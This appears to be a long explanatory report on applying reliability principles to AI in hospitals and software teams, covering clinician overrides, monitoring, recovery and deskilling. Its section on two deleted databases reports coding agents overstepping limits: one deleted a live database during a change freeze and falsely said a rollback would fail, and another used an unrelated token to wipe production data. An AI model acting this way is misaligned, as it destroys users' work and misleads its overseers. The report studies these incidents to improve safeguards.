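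Sepsis Watch, a prediction tool at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, shows what hospitals can miss when they leave clinicians out of monitoring. Wong and colleagues note that its published accuracy is generally higher than that of the new version of Epic's sepsis model. But a score helps patients only if someone acts on it. At Duke, nurses watched the scores and phoned emergency department doctors about high-risk patients. Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the tool and found that in making these calls, they did work nobody had planned. The nurses read the patient's chart before calling, learned when a busy doctor would listen, and found tactful ways to raise a concern with someone who outranked them.

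The model's AUC would not measure this work. If the hospital replaced these nurses with an automatic message, doctors might begin to ignore the tool even though its measured accuracy stayed the same. Duke or any other hospital could track how long it takes from an alert to a decision and how often the doctor acts. It could also ask the nurses every month what problems they have had to work around. Sensitivity to operations requires knowing how people actually use the tool, and the nurses' answers would describe that.

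Accreditors are starting to examine how organizations run AI. URAC, a US accreditor, now has a program on how organizations govern AI in their workflows and decisions. *Under the Microscope* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes the experience of going through it. Good governance makes monitoring more likely, but having a committee and a policy doesn't show that a particular model still works. A hospital could learn more if the accreditor picked one tool and asked for last month's results, the threshold for action, and the name of the person responsible.

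### When the monitoring itself fails

Monitoring also needs checking, as a small health care business discovered. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) examines six months of records from a platform that handles the business's notes, scheduling and payroll. The platform's operator had no formal training in software engineering and built it with coding agents. One agent wrote the code and another reviewed it. The operator tried each change on a private copy before approving it, and the agents had no access to live data.

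This worked well for anything the operator could see, such as a page that did not load. The clearest failures were in functions that nobody sees in ordinary use, including backups, audits and the monitors themselves. Ferris and Bonilla drew four questions from them:

| Question to ask of any check | What went wrong | A better check |
|---|---|---|
| Does it observe the result that matters? | Monitors confirmed steps in the backup process, but not that a usable backup existed | Restore a backup and open it |
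| Is there evidence that it ran? | An audit stopped running without reporting a failure | Send a warning when no result arrives |
| Do missing results stay visible? | A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result | Divide by the number of checks expected |
| Can a wrong result cause harm? | A monitor mistook long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service | Have the monitor notify a person before it acts |

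Leaving missing results out of a calculation can be misleading. If 100 checks should run but only 80 return a result, and 76 of those pass, a report that ignores the missing 20 shows a pass rate of 95%, although only 76 of the 100 checks are known to have passed. A hospital would make the same mistake if it calculated the accuracy of its sepsis alerts only from those that doctors followed up. Doctors tend to follow up the alerts they believe, so the tool would look more accurate than it is.

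This case covers one platform and one operator, so it cannot show how common such failures are. The operator also helped create the system being judged, and the reviewing agents came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they could have shared its blind spots. Still, the monitors failed even though the operator had put considerable care into them. When Ferris and Bonilla compared the platform's checks with established security and privacy standards, the checks already covered 69 of 84 items.

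The operator's best defense was to have the team recreate past failures and confirm that the relevant test would catch them. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," the operator told Ferris and Bonilla. A hospital could test its drift monitor the same way by giving it a month of old data with the blood results removed. If nobody gets a warning, the monitor would probably also miss a real fault in the laboratory's data feed.

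## Letting the people who know most decide, and overrule the AI

A warning that an AI tool has gone wrong is useful only if someone who understands the problem is allowed to act on it. Under the principle of deference to expertise, that person could be a nurse who switches off a faulty alert or a radiologist who rejects a model's answer. Stopping a system is often safer than replacing its answer with one's own, so an organization should treat these as separate powers.

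### Why any sailor can stop a landing

Even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can stop flight operations, because there may be no time to ask a superior. Rochlin and colleagues report that the Navy did not punish sailors who were wrong and often publicly congratulated those who were right, so a sailor in doubt had good reason to stop operations.

Leveson and colleagues accept that this rule works but think high-reliability researchers drew too broad a lesson from it. The rule only lets the sailor abort a landing. There is usually little other traffic around a carrier, so aborting is almost always safe, and the sailor can decide to do it without knowing what is happening elsewhere.

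At a busy airport, by contrast, neither the pilot nor any single controller has enough information to be sure that a plane abandoning its landing will stay clear of other aircraft. Abandoning a landing is right if there is a clear danger on the runway, but some pilots who did so came too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Leveson and colleagues still want pilots to be able to abandon a landing, but they say the people who design runways and traffic procedures have to make it safe.

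Some staff who departed from procedures have prevented accidents and others have caused them, and people can usually tell which only in hindsight.

Even on the carrier, the person closest to the problem does not make every decision. Officers from many units negotiate the next day's flight plan because it involves trade-offs among training, maintenance and fuel. A superior decides by direct order only in the rare case that they cannot agree.

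### Switching off an alert or halting a release

Stopping an AI system is like aborting a landing if the system is safe once stopped and no other important goal suffers. The same action can meet this test in one place and fail it in another:

| Decision | Safe for one person to make when | Needs wider information when |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a radiotherapy session | The patient can have the treatment later that day | Earlier delays have already interrupted the treatment |
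| Switch off a sepsis alert | Staff still check every patient as they did before the alert | Staff have come to rely on the alert |
| Hold back a software release | The old version still works | The release closes a security hole that attackers are using |
| Stop a coding agent | It is working on a copy | It is halfway through changing a live database |

Who should overrule the AI also depends on how many people the decision affects. A nurse who has just examined a patient knows enough to silence a repeated sepsis alert for that patient, but may not know that switching the tool off for the whole hospital would affect another ward that is short of staff that night and depending on it.

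With preparation, an organization can make it safe to stop its AI in more situations. Leveson and colleagues recommend separating the parts of a system, so that a local decision has only local effects, and training staff in standard emergency responses. For example, a hospital could let each ward switch off its own alerts and require a nurse to check every patient for sepsis at set times while they are off. Anyone on the ward could then safely switch them off.

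When no safe state exists, the person who sees the danger should still be able to raise an alarm immediately, but someone with a wider view has to help decide what to do. This will be common in health care, where doing nothing has its own risks.

### Who the expert is

A sailor who sees a danger on deck usually understands it too, but knowledge about an AI tool is divided among people who may never meet, as a British study illustrates. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested a Google system on past mammograms from about 45,600 women at two London centers. Two people normally read each mammogram, but in the study the system replaced the second reader, and a pair of human readers settled disagreements.

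Those readers could see a woman's earlier mammograms, which the system did not analyze. The developer knew that only 0.9% of the system's training images came from Siemens machines, which make up 16% of the machines in the national program. Each center knew which machines it used, and whoever maintained them would know about software upgrades. In earlier research, one such upgrade had changed an AI tool's performance. The system also flagged some cancers that human readers had missed.

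Nobody is an expert on everything, so it makes more sense to assign each question to the people who can answer it. A clinician can best judge whether a patient's history contradicts the AI's answer. The data team can check whether the tool is receiving the right data today, and the vendor can say whether anyone tested it on this type of machine. The decision about how many false alarms to accept affects all of them, so they should negotiate it, as the carrier's officers negotiate the flight plan.

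Rank is a poor guide to who knows the answer. The Sepsis Watch nurses at Duke knew how to get a doctor's attention in ways their superiors had not planned for. Amazon reportedly required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes, though the company denies this. Such a rule would help only if the senior engineer understood the change better than the junior one.

Deference to expertise could even mean deferring to the model, if it is more accurate than the staff at a particular task. But someone must still recognize when the model lacks an important fact.

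### Questioning an answer that comes without reasons

Permission to overrule a model is little use to a doctor who cannot tell whether its answer is right. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) studied how 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital dealt with this problem. Over ten months from January 2019, the researchers spent more than 500 hours in three departments watching the radiologists make over 1,000 diagnoses. When an AI tool was available, the radiologists formed their own judgment before looking at its answer. The two usually differed, and none of the tools gave reasons for their answers.

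Only the radiologists diagnosing lung cancer regularly used the AI's answers. When the tool marked a possible growth, they zoomed in, scrolled through the surrounding images, adjusted the contrast and looked at older scans. One radiologist, puzzled by three marks, investigated each, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call this work "AI interrogation practices".

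On a typical day, each breast radiologist assessed more than 100 patients and spent under three minutes per patient. After years of unexplained marks, they were convinced that the tool added little, so they usually dismissed its marks after a glance. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said.

The third department estimated children's bone age by comparing an X-ray of the hand with textbook pictures, one for each year of age. The AI gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", which the radiologists could not check against pictures a year apart. They looked at the same X-ray again and rarely changed their minds.

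The lung radiologists could not see inside their model any better than the others could, but they had enough other evidence to test its answers and were willing to spend time doing so. A hospital can provide time and evidence even if it cannot explain the model. It can also check whether it is using the features the vendor offers. The bone-age tool's underlying technology could map the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the result, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

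Lebovitz and colleagues argue that a doctor who cannot question an AI's answers is not really supervising it. But the hospital lacked full follow-up on patients, so nobody knows which department's habits led to better diagnoses. The breast radiologists may have been right to ignore a poor tool, and the lung radiologists may have adopted some of their tool's errors.

Better explanations might help doctors decide when to overrule an AI. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that doctors should be able to understand how a model reached its recommendation, so that they can decide whether to change their own judgment. The evidence is mixed. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors who saw an AI's standard answer scored 5 points higher than doctors without AI, but the difference could be due to chance. The format of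 the advice had a large effect. The dermatology doctors in Chanda's study often gave up a correct answer when the AI's sources seemed to support a wrong one, so a hospital should test whether explanations help its staff reject bad answers as well as accept good ones.

### Whether people and AI do better together

A person who can tell when an AI is wrong should do better with it than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

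The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One team found both patterns with the same experimental design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
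| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied, so their analysis is largely about how well people choose between their own answer and the AI's.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) later pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI and found much the same pattern. People with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the results included a score for AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.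 But the two analyses agree even though they share almost no studies.

Recent medical trials show how accuracy can be lost when experts have the final say. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult written cases of kidney disease to 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists. Doctors without AI included the correct diagnosis among their top three 37.2% of the time. Doctors who saw suggestions from GPT-5 did so 57.5% of the time, and GPT-5 alone did so 77.1% of the time.

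The doctors who used AI answered each case once before seeing its suggestion. In 178 cases they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but they corrected only 85 of these. When they were right at first and GPT-5 was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer in only one of 69 cases. Automation bias hardly affected these doctors, who made far more errors by keeping their own wrong answers.

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found a similar problem in endoscopy, where examiners disregarded correct AI guidance in about 16% of decisions. But in Everett's trial, which *From Tool to Teammate* also reports, the AI alone did not score significantly better than doctors who worked with it.

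These trials do not show that a hospital should let AI diagnose patients alone. In a written case, someone has already selected the information, whereas a doctor has to find out what matters by talking to the patient and examining them. In a review of 4,609 studies that Bentegeac and colleagues cite, language models outperformed people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and did so less often when the task was realistic or the clinicians were experienced.

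Organizations can also combine answers from people and AI instead of giving people a veto. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed several people with several AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models tended to make different mistakes. A ward rarely has several doctors free to diagnose each patient, but a hospital might find them for its hardest cases.

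Another option is to divide the work between people and AI, as the physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar recommend for radiology, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). In one of their options, described in Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology*, AI handles routine cases alone and passes the difficult ones to radiologists. The 2026 meta-analysis gives some support, since combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this was only an association. Someone or something also has to recognize which cases are difficult.

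### When overrides lower accuracy

Suppose an AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and staff override it in 100. Thirty of the overrides fix errors, and the other 70 replace correct answers with wrong ones. The number of correct answers falls to

$$950 + 30 - 70 = 910,$$

so accuracy drops from 95% to 91%. Yet these staff are not careless. They fixed 30 of the AI's 50 errors, or 60%, and left 93% of its correct answers alone. Their overrides did harm because the AI had 19 correct answers for every wrong one, which gave them far more chances to spoil an answer than to fix one.

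In general, if the AI's error rate is $e$, and staff fix a share $f$ of its errors and spoil a share $s$ of its correct answers, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = e f - (1 - e)s.$$

The same staff would improve the accuracy of a weaker AI's answers. If the AI were right in only 800 of 1,000 cases, they would fix 120 errors and spoil about 59 correct answers, raising accuracy from 80% to about 86%. Their overrides stop helping once the AI is right about 89% of the time. Upgrading the model can therefore make their overrides harmful, even if nobody changes how they work.

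*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) found override results close to the made-up ones. Thirteen clinicians diagnosed 100 images, then diagnosed them again three months later with an AI's answers in view. The AI alone got the main diagnosis right 95% of the time. The clinicians' first diagnoses had differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. When they saw its answers, they accepted 395 of these and rejected 104, and only 33 of the rejections led to a correct diagnosis.

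Seniority helped less than one might expect:

| Group | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Correct after rejecting the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | 11 of 26 |
| Senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% | 14 of 30 |
| Junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% | 8 of 48 |

All three groups improved with AI, but all scored below the AI's 95%. The test probably overstated the AI's accuracy, because Yi and colleagues had removed every image on which two experts disagreed. The clinicians also had no patient to examine and took a median of three seconds per image. Overrides by doctors with more time and information might be much better.

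Overrides in the breast-screening study were far more accurate. The system wrongly recommended further tests for women without cancer 3,124 times, and the human readers overruled it in 2,307 of those cases. They also overruled it in 93 cases where the woman had cancer or later developed it. Of the overrides in these two groups, 96% were right.

Those 93 mistakes mattered disproportionately, because a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary test. A first reader and the AI together flagged about a third of the cancers that otherwise appeared between screenings or at the next round, but only 8% to 9% of them remained flagged after human readers settled disagreements. Some of the lost warnings might have been of little use, though, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had recorded the cancer's location.

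### What to measure before changing the rules

The number of overrides shows little by itself. If staff rarely override an AI, it may be accurate, or they may have stopped checking it. To tell whether overrides help, an organization needs to record the AI's answer, the answer the person gave before seeing it, and the final decision, then find out which were right.

In some cases, a later test result shows which answer was right. For others, independent experts should review a sample without knowing which answer came from the AI. The sample must include cases in which staff agreed with the AI. In the made-up example, reviewing only the 100 overrides would miss the 20 errors that staff let through, so nobody could calculate the accuracy of the AI or of the final decisions.

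A hundred overrides are enough for a rough estimate of how often overrides fix errors. If 30 of them do, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way, so most such overrides very probably do not fix errors. As with planted errors, though, the numbers are too small to judge individuals.

The organization should also weigh the harm. In the made-up example, overrides would still be worthwhile if the average error they fixed would have done more than

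$$\frac{70}{30} \approx 2.3$$

times as much harm as the average error they introduced. Staff, and where possible patients, should help set those weights before anyone sees the results.

It should then look for the kinds of override that work. Suppose staff made 40 of the 100 overrides because they knew something the AI did not, such as a result from another hospital, and 25 of these fixed errors while 15 spoiled correct answers. The other 60 were differences of opinion about the same evidence, and only five of those fixed errors. If staff made only the first 40, the total would be

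$$950 + 25 - 15 = 960,$$

and accuracy would be 96%, better than the AI alone. The hospital could let staff make such overrides freely and ask a second person to look at the rest. Banning them all would throw away the 25 useful corrections, and it might also cost staff the skill they need when the AI fails.

Staff should keep the authority to stop an AI's action even if their overrides are often wrong. A doctor who is wrong about half the time when disputing the AI's dose can still safely hold it for five minutes while a pharmacist checks, provided the patient can wait. The hospital should protect the doctor from punishment for holding the dose, as the Navy protects its sailors, and keep a tally of the pharmacist's findings, restarting it whenever the model changes.

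## Preparing to recover when the AI fails

Stopping a faulty AI system prevents further errors, but someone still has to repair the damage and finish the day's work. Suppose a hospital discovers on Monday that its ambient scribe has been writing wrong doses since an update on Thursday. The damage is smaller if only one clinic received the update. Staff have to restore the old version and correct the notes, while doctors write new notes themselves. Commitment to resilience therefore requires the capacity to limit how far a failure spreads, restore the service, and do the work without the AI.

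### Staged release and rollback

Software teams limit the spread of a bad change by releasing it in stages. A team might give a new version to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and look for problems before each step. If it finds one, it can roll back to the previous version. If a new version crashes for the first 1% of users and the team takes 30 minutes to notice and roll back, the crash does as much harm as an 18-second outage for everyone.

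Staged release works less well when a model keeps running but gets slightly worse. Suppose an update raises the scribe's rate of wrong doses from one in 1,000 notes to two. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, staff would have to check about 23,500 notes from each version, and by then the new version would have written about 47 wrong doses. They could detect the change sooner by running both versions on saved recordings in which doctors mention many doses.

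A rollback restores an earlier version of the program but does not undo what the faulty version has already done. If the scribe wrote 300 notes a day for four days, staff have 1,200 notes to recheck, and they can find them only if each note records which version wrote it. A hospital that buys its model depends on the vendor to keep the old version available.

### The error budget

An error budget helps a team decide when to stop taking risks. A service with a 99.9% availability target may be down for 0.1% of the time, which over 30 days is

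$$30 \times 24 \times 60 \times 0.001 = 43.2 \text{ minutes.}$$

A team that has used five of those minutes can keep releasing new features. Once it has used them all, it pauses risky changes and works on reliability, but still releases urgent repairs.

A hospital could set a similar budget for wrong answers, but this is practical only for common, visible mistakes. Measuring rare mistakes would require staff to check too many notes, and counting staff reports instead would reward people for not reporting. The hospital would still need to investigate each serious error, even if the scribe was within budget.

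Error budgets also give little warning of a rare disaster. A single 30-hour outage uses up almost 42 months of a 99.9% budget, and the team's record may have been perfect the day before.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on all changes. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation said a rollback covered database changes.

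The freeze failed because it was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to change the live database. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and starting work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Separating the databases is the most dependable of these measures because it works even when an agent ignores instructions.

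A more damaging deletion followed on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes how a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a problem with a login credential while working on a test copy. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

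Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could delete data. PocketOS had also given the agent explicit safety rules, and Cursor's instructions prohibited destructive commands the user had not requested. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing."

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token gave access to the whole account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its setup process did not make the choice obvious. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a program that sent the same command deleted the volume immediately.

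Railway had an earlier warning about this difference. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on its support forum, another customer asked for help recovering a volume deleted on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. An employee explained that deletions by programs were permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made on the website. The answer was correct, but an organization preoccupied with failure would also ask why deletions by programs had no such window. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on May 1 that the window now covered both kinds of deletion.

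| Safeguard | Replit, 2025 | PocketOS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from live data | Missing | The agent worked on a test copy, but the token reached the live data |
| Limits enforced by software | Missing; the freeze was an instruction | Missing; the safety rules were instructions |
| A way to undo the deletion | Rollback worked | Missing for deletions by programs |
| Knowing how to restore the data | Missing | Missing |

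In both cases the data was recoverable, but its owner had reason to think it was not. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the database. By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reports. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters, and that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable.

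A failure drill could have revealed much of this beforehand. In a simple one, engineers restore last night's backup to a spare server, check that yesterday's bookings are there and record how long the restore takes. PocketOS would have discovered that it had no recent backup it could restore without Railway's help. If the restore takes three hours, the team also learns that one deletion would use four months of a 99.9% error budget.

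An organization that passes a recovery drill may still be unable to recover if its AI agent can destroy the backup. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Stephanie Jarmak (2026) advises keeping the means of recovery out of reach of anything that might destroy the original. Engineers can test this by trying to delete a dummy backup with the agent's credentials. Jarmak also recommends deliberately interrupting agents at different points in a task. These interruptions can expose errors that occur on restart. For example, an agent that stops after sending a refund but before recording it may send the refund again when it restarts.

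A 48-hour undo window also helps only if someone notices the problem in time. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, and a company closed for the weekend would have found out too late. Railway's documentation now recommends protecting a live database with scheduled snapshots, continuous records that can return it to any recent moment, and a copy the customer makes and can keep elsewhere. Continuous records are especially useful when an agent has been changing data unnoticed for days, since the latest snapshot may already contain its mistakes.

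### Working without the tool

While the database was gone, Crane spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. This was possible only because those records were stored outside PocketOS. Hospitals should plan such a fallback in advance. The plan should name who can switch the AI off, what replaces it, which patients can wait, and how staff will later add missing information to the records.

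The plan should also estimate how much extra staff time the work would take without the AI. Suppose that a radiotherapy department treats 12 new patients a day, and that checking the AI's outline of a patient's organs takes 15 minutes while drawing one by hand takes 75. Without the AI, the department needs another 12 hours of skilled work every day. If it reduced its staff after buying the tool, it will have to postpone treatments. Aircraft carriers avoided this problem by running units below full capacity, but a hospital that buys AI to save money may be reluctant to pay for spare staff.

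A drill on a quiet day would show whether the estimate is right and whether everyone can still draw an outline. It should cover a tool that seems to be giving wrong answers as well as an outage. In an outage, everyone knows they have to work by hand, but when a tool is suspect, someone has to decide to stop using it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation deprives people of the practice they need to take over when the automation fails. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where an experienced operator can bring a plant smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the automation may perform like a beginner. Yet people usually have to take over when something has gone wrong,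 which requires more skill than normal operation.

People who have only been watching also lack a detailed picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that.

The loss of skill may not show for years. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would not have the same skills. If so, a hospital could switch to AI, find that its senior doctors manage well without it, and still be unprepared for an AI failure after those doctors retire.

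Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impractical. But nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of, so training also has to teach general problem-solving. She added that the best automation may require the most training, because its operators get so little practice on the job. The argument is persuasive, but the paper does not measure how quickly skills fade.

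### The colonoscopy studies

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of skill among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021 the centers introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it only on some days.

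In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). In the three months after, they did so in 145 of 648 procedures done without AI (22.4%). The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. The total number of procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022 and the centers gave the freed appointments to people on their waiting lists. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have examined them faster, but the researchers had no data on examination times. The fall was also largest at the center with the highest starting rate, which may have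 been partly due to chance.

The results with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of AI-assisted procedures, which was also below the rate of 28.4% before the AI arrived. If only their unaided skill had declined, the AI should have made up for much of the loss. A change in patients or workload could explain both low rates, but doctors may also have searched less carefully, with or without the AI, once they were used to it.

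If the AI caused the fall, these doctors may have got used to waiting for its marks. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when they used such a tool. The doctors in their own study probably had not forgotten how to do a colonoscopy, because they had an average of almost 28 years' experience and three months is a short time to lose a skill.

In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) replied that when a tool takes over one part of the job, doctors may reasonably shift their attention to other parts. They still want hospitals to schedule practice with the AI off and to measure performance both with and without it. Another letter, by Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, recommended sessions without AI for trainees. Budzyń and two colleagues answered that their work was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needed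 rigorous trials.

A Norwegian trial provided a partial answer in June 2026. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
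|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. But the results for experienced doctors are consistent with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss.

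Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Perhaps the harm disappears once doctors stop expecting help. A third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), makes that explanation less certain. Doctors at one center also switched between rooms with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not decline over three years.

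However, the patients in that study may not have been comparable. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. In *Reply to Henry and East*, published in February 2026, the researchers say this probably reflects unmeasured differences between the patients. They add that the studies of skill loss differ too much to support a firm conclusion.

Colonoscopy is a mild test of Bainbridge's argument, since the doctor still steers the camera and searches the bowel. A tool that does the whole job leaves people much less to practice. Some trainees may even learn from the AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with it got better results in later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

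### Programmers who let AI write the code

Coding agents are closer to Bainbridge's case because they can do the whole task. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students completed programming tasks with or without AI. Those with AI scored higher on the tasks (89% vs. 69%) but lower on a quiz about the work (41% vs. 53%). The quiz gap was about the same two days later, which suggests that the students with AI had learned less rather than forgotten faster. Right after the session, 12 of the 29 students with AI could not recall a single line of the code, compared with one of the 26 without it. Students without AI spent nearly twice as long on one task, so some of their advantage on the quiz may have come from the extra time.

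Professionals show a similar pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI did not finish the task significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later quiz. Engineers who delegated the work to the AI tended to learn less than those who stayed engaged with it, but they chose how to use the AI, so delegation may not have caused the difference.

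A longer-term study, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site where programmers practice for contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except among those linked to two elite competitions. Those competitors may use AI to support their practice rather than replace it, but the study cannot show whether AI caused the difference.

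The experiment that most resembles an AI outage tested simple arithmetic. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved 15 fraction problems, some with an AI assistant and some without. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the AI did worse on these and were less persistent.

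*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that experiments like these do not establish a lasting loss of skill. They mostly show that people learn less about a new task when AI does it for them. That is still a problem for engineers who respond to incidents, because they may have to repair code that an agent wrote and nobody studied. No participant in these experiments had to repair a failing service under pressure, so the size of the effect in a real outage could be quite different. A team could measure it in its own drills by comparing how long engineers take to repair a fault in code they wrote and a similar fault in code an agent wrote.

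### What practice costs

Practicing without AI can harm patients if the AI is good. Suppose a clinic does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and switches the AI off for 50 of them. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, doctors would miss adenomas in about four more of the 50 patients than they would with the AI on. If the AI were unavailable for 20 procedures a year, and lack of practice reduced detection by the six points seen in the Polish study, the practice would help only about one patient a year.

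Outages alone would not justify switching the AI off. But doctors also need their own skill every day to find growths the AI does not mark, and AI has often helped less in routine use than in trials, so less is lost by switching it off.

Hospitals can avoid most of this trade-off by letting staff practice first and giving the patient the AI's help afterward. A radiotherapy specialist could draw one outline in 20 by hand, then compare it with the AI's before treatment. With the made-up times above, that would take the department about three extra hours a week. Colonoscopy doctors could practice on recorded examinations. Either method would let the hospital measure how well its staff work without AI and notice early if they are getting worse.

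## What changes when AI output outgrows human review

Skilled reviewers can catch an AI's mistakes only if they have time to look for them. Suppose a software team has 40 hours a day for reviewing code, and its engineers and their AI tools produce 80 changes a day. Reviewers can then give each change

$$\frac{40 \times 60}{80} = 30 \text{ minutes.}$$

If AI doubles the output to 160 changes, the team has to halve the time per change, skip half the changes, or find another 40 hours of review a day. To compare these choices, suppose that 5% of changes contain a serious defect, that a 30-minute review catches 80% of the defects, and that a 15-minute review catches 60%. (All these figures are made up.)

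| Arrangement | Defects a day | Defects that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 80 changes, 30 minutes each | 4 | 0.8 |
| 160 changes, 15 minutes each | 8 | 3.2 |
| 160 changes, half of them skipped | 8 | 4.8 |
| 160 changes, twice the review hours | 8 | 1.6 |

When output doubles, twice as many defects get through even with twice the review hours. The team might accept that in exchange for the extra output. But if the team instead halves the review time per change, four times as many get through, and it could return to 0.8 missed defects a day only if the share of changes with a defect fell from 5% to 1.25%. Reviewers in this example are as alert as before but have less time for each change.

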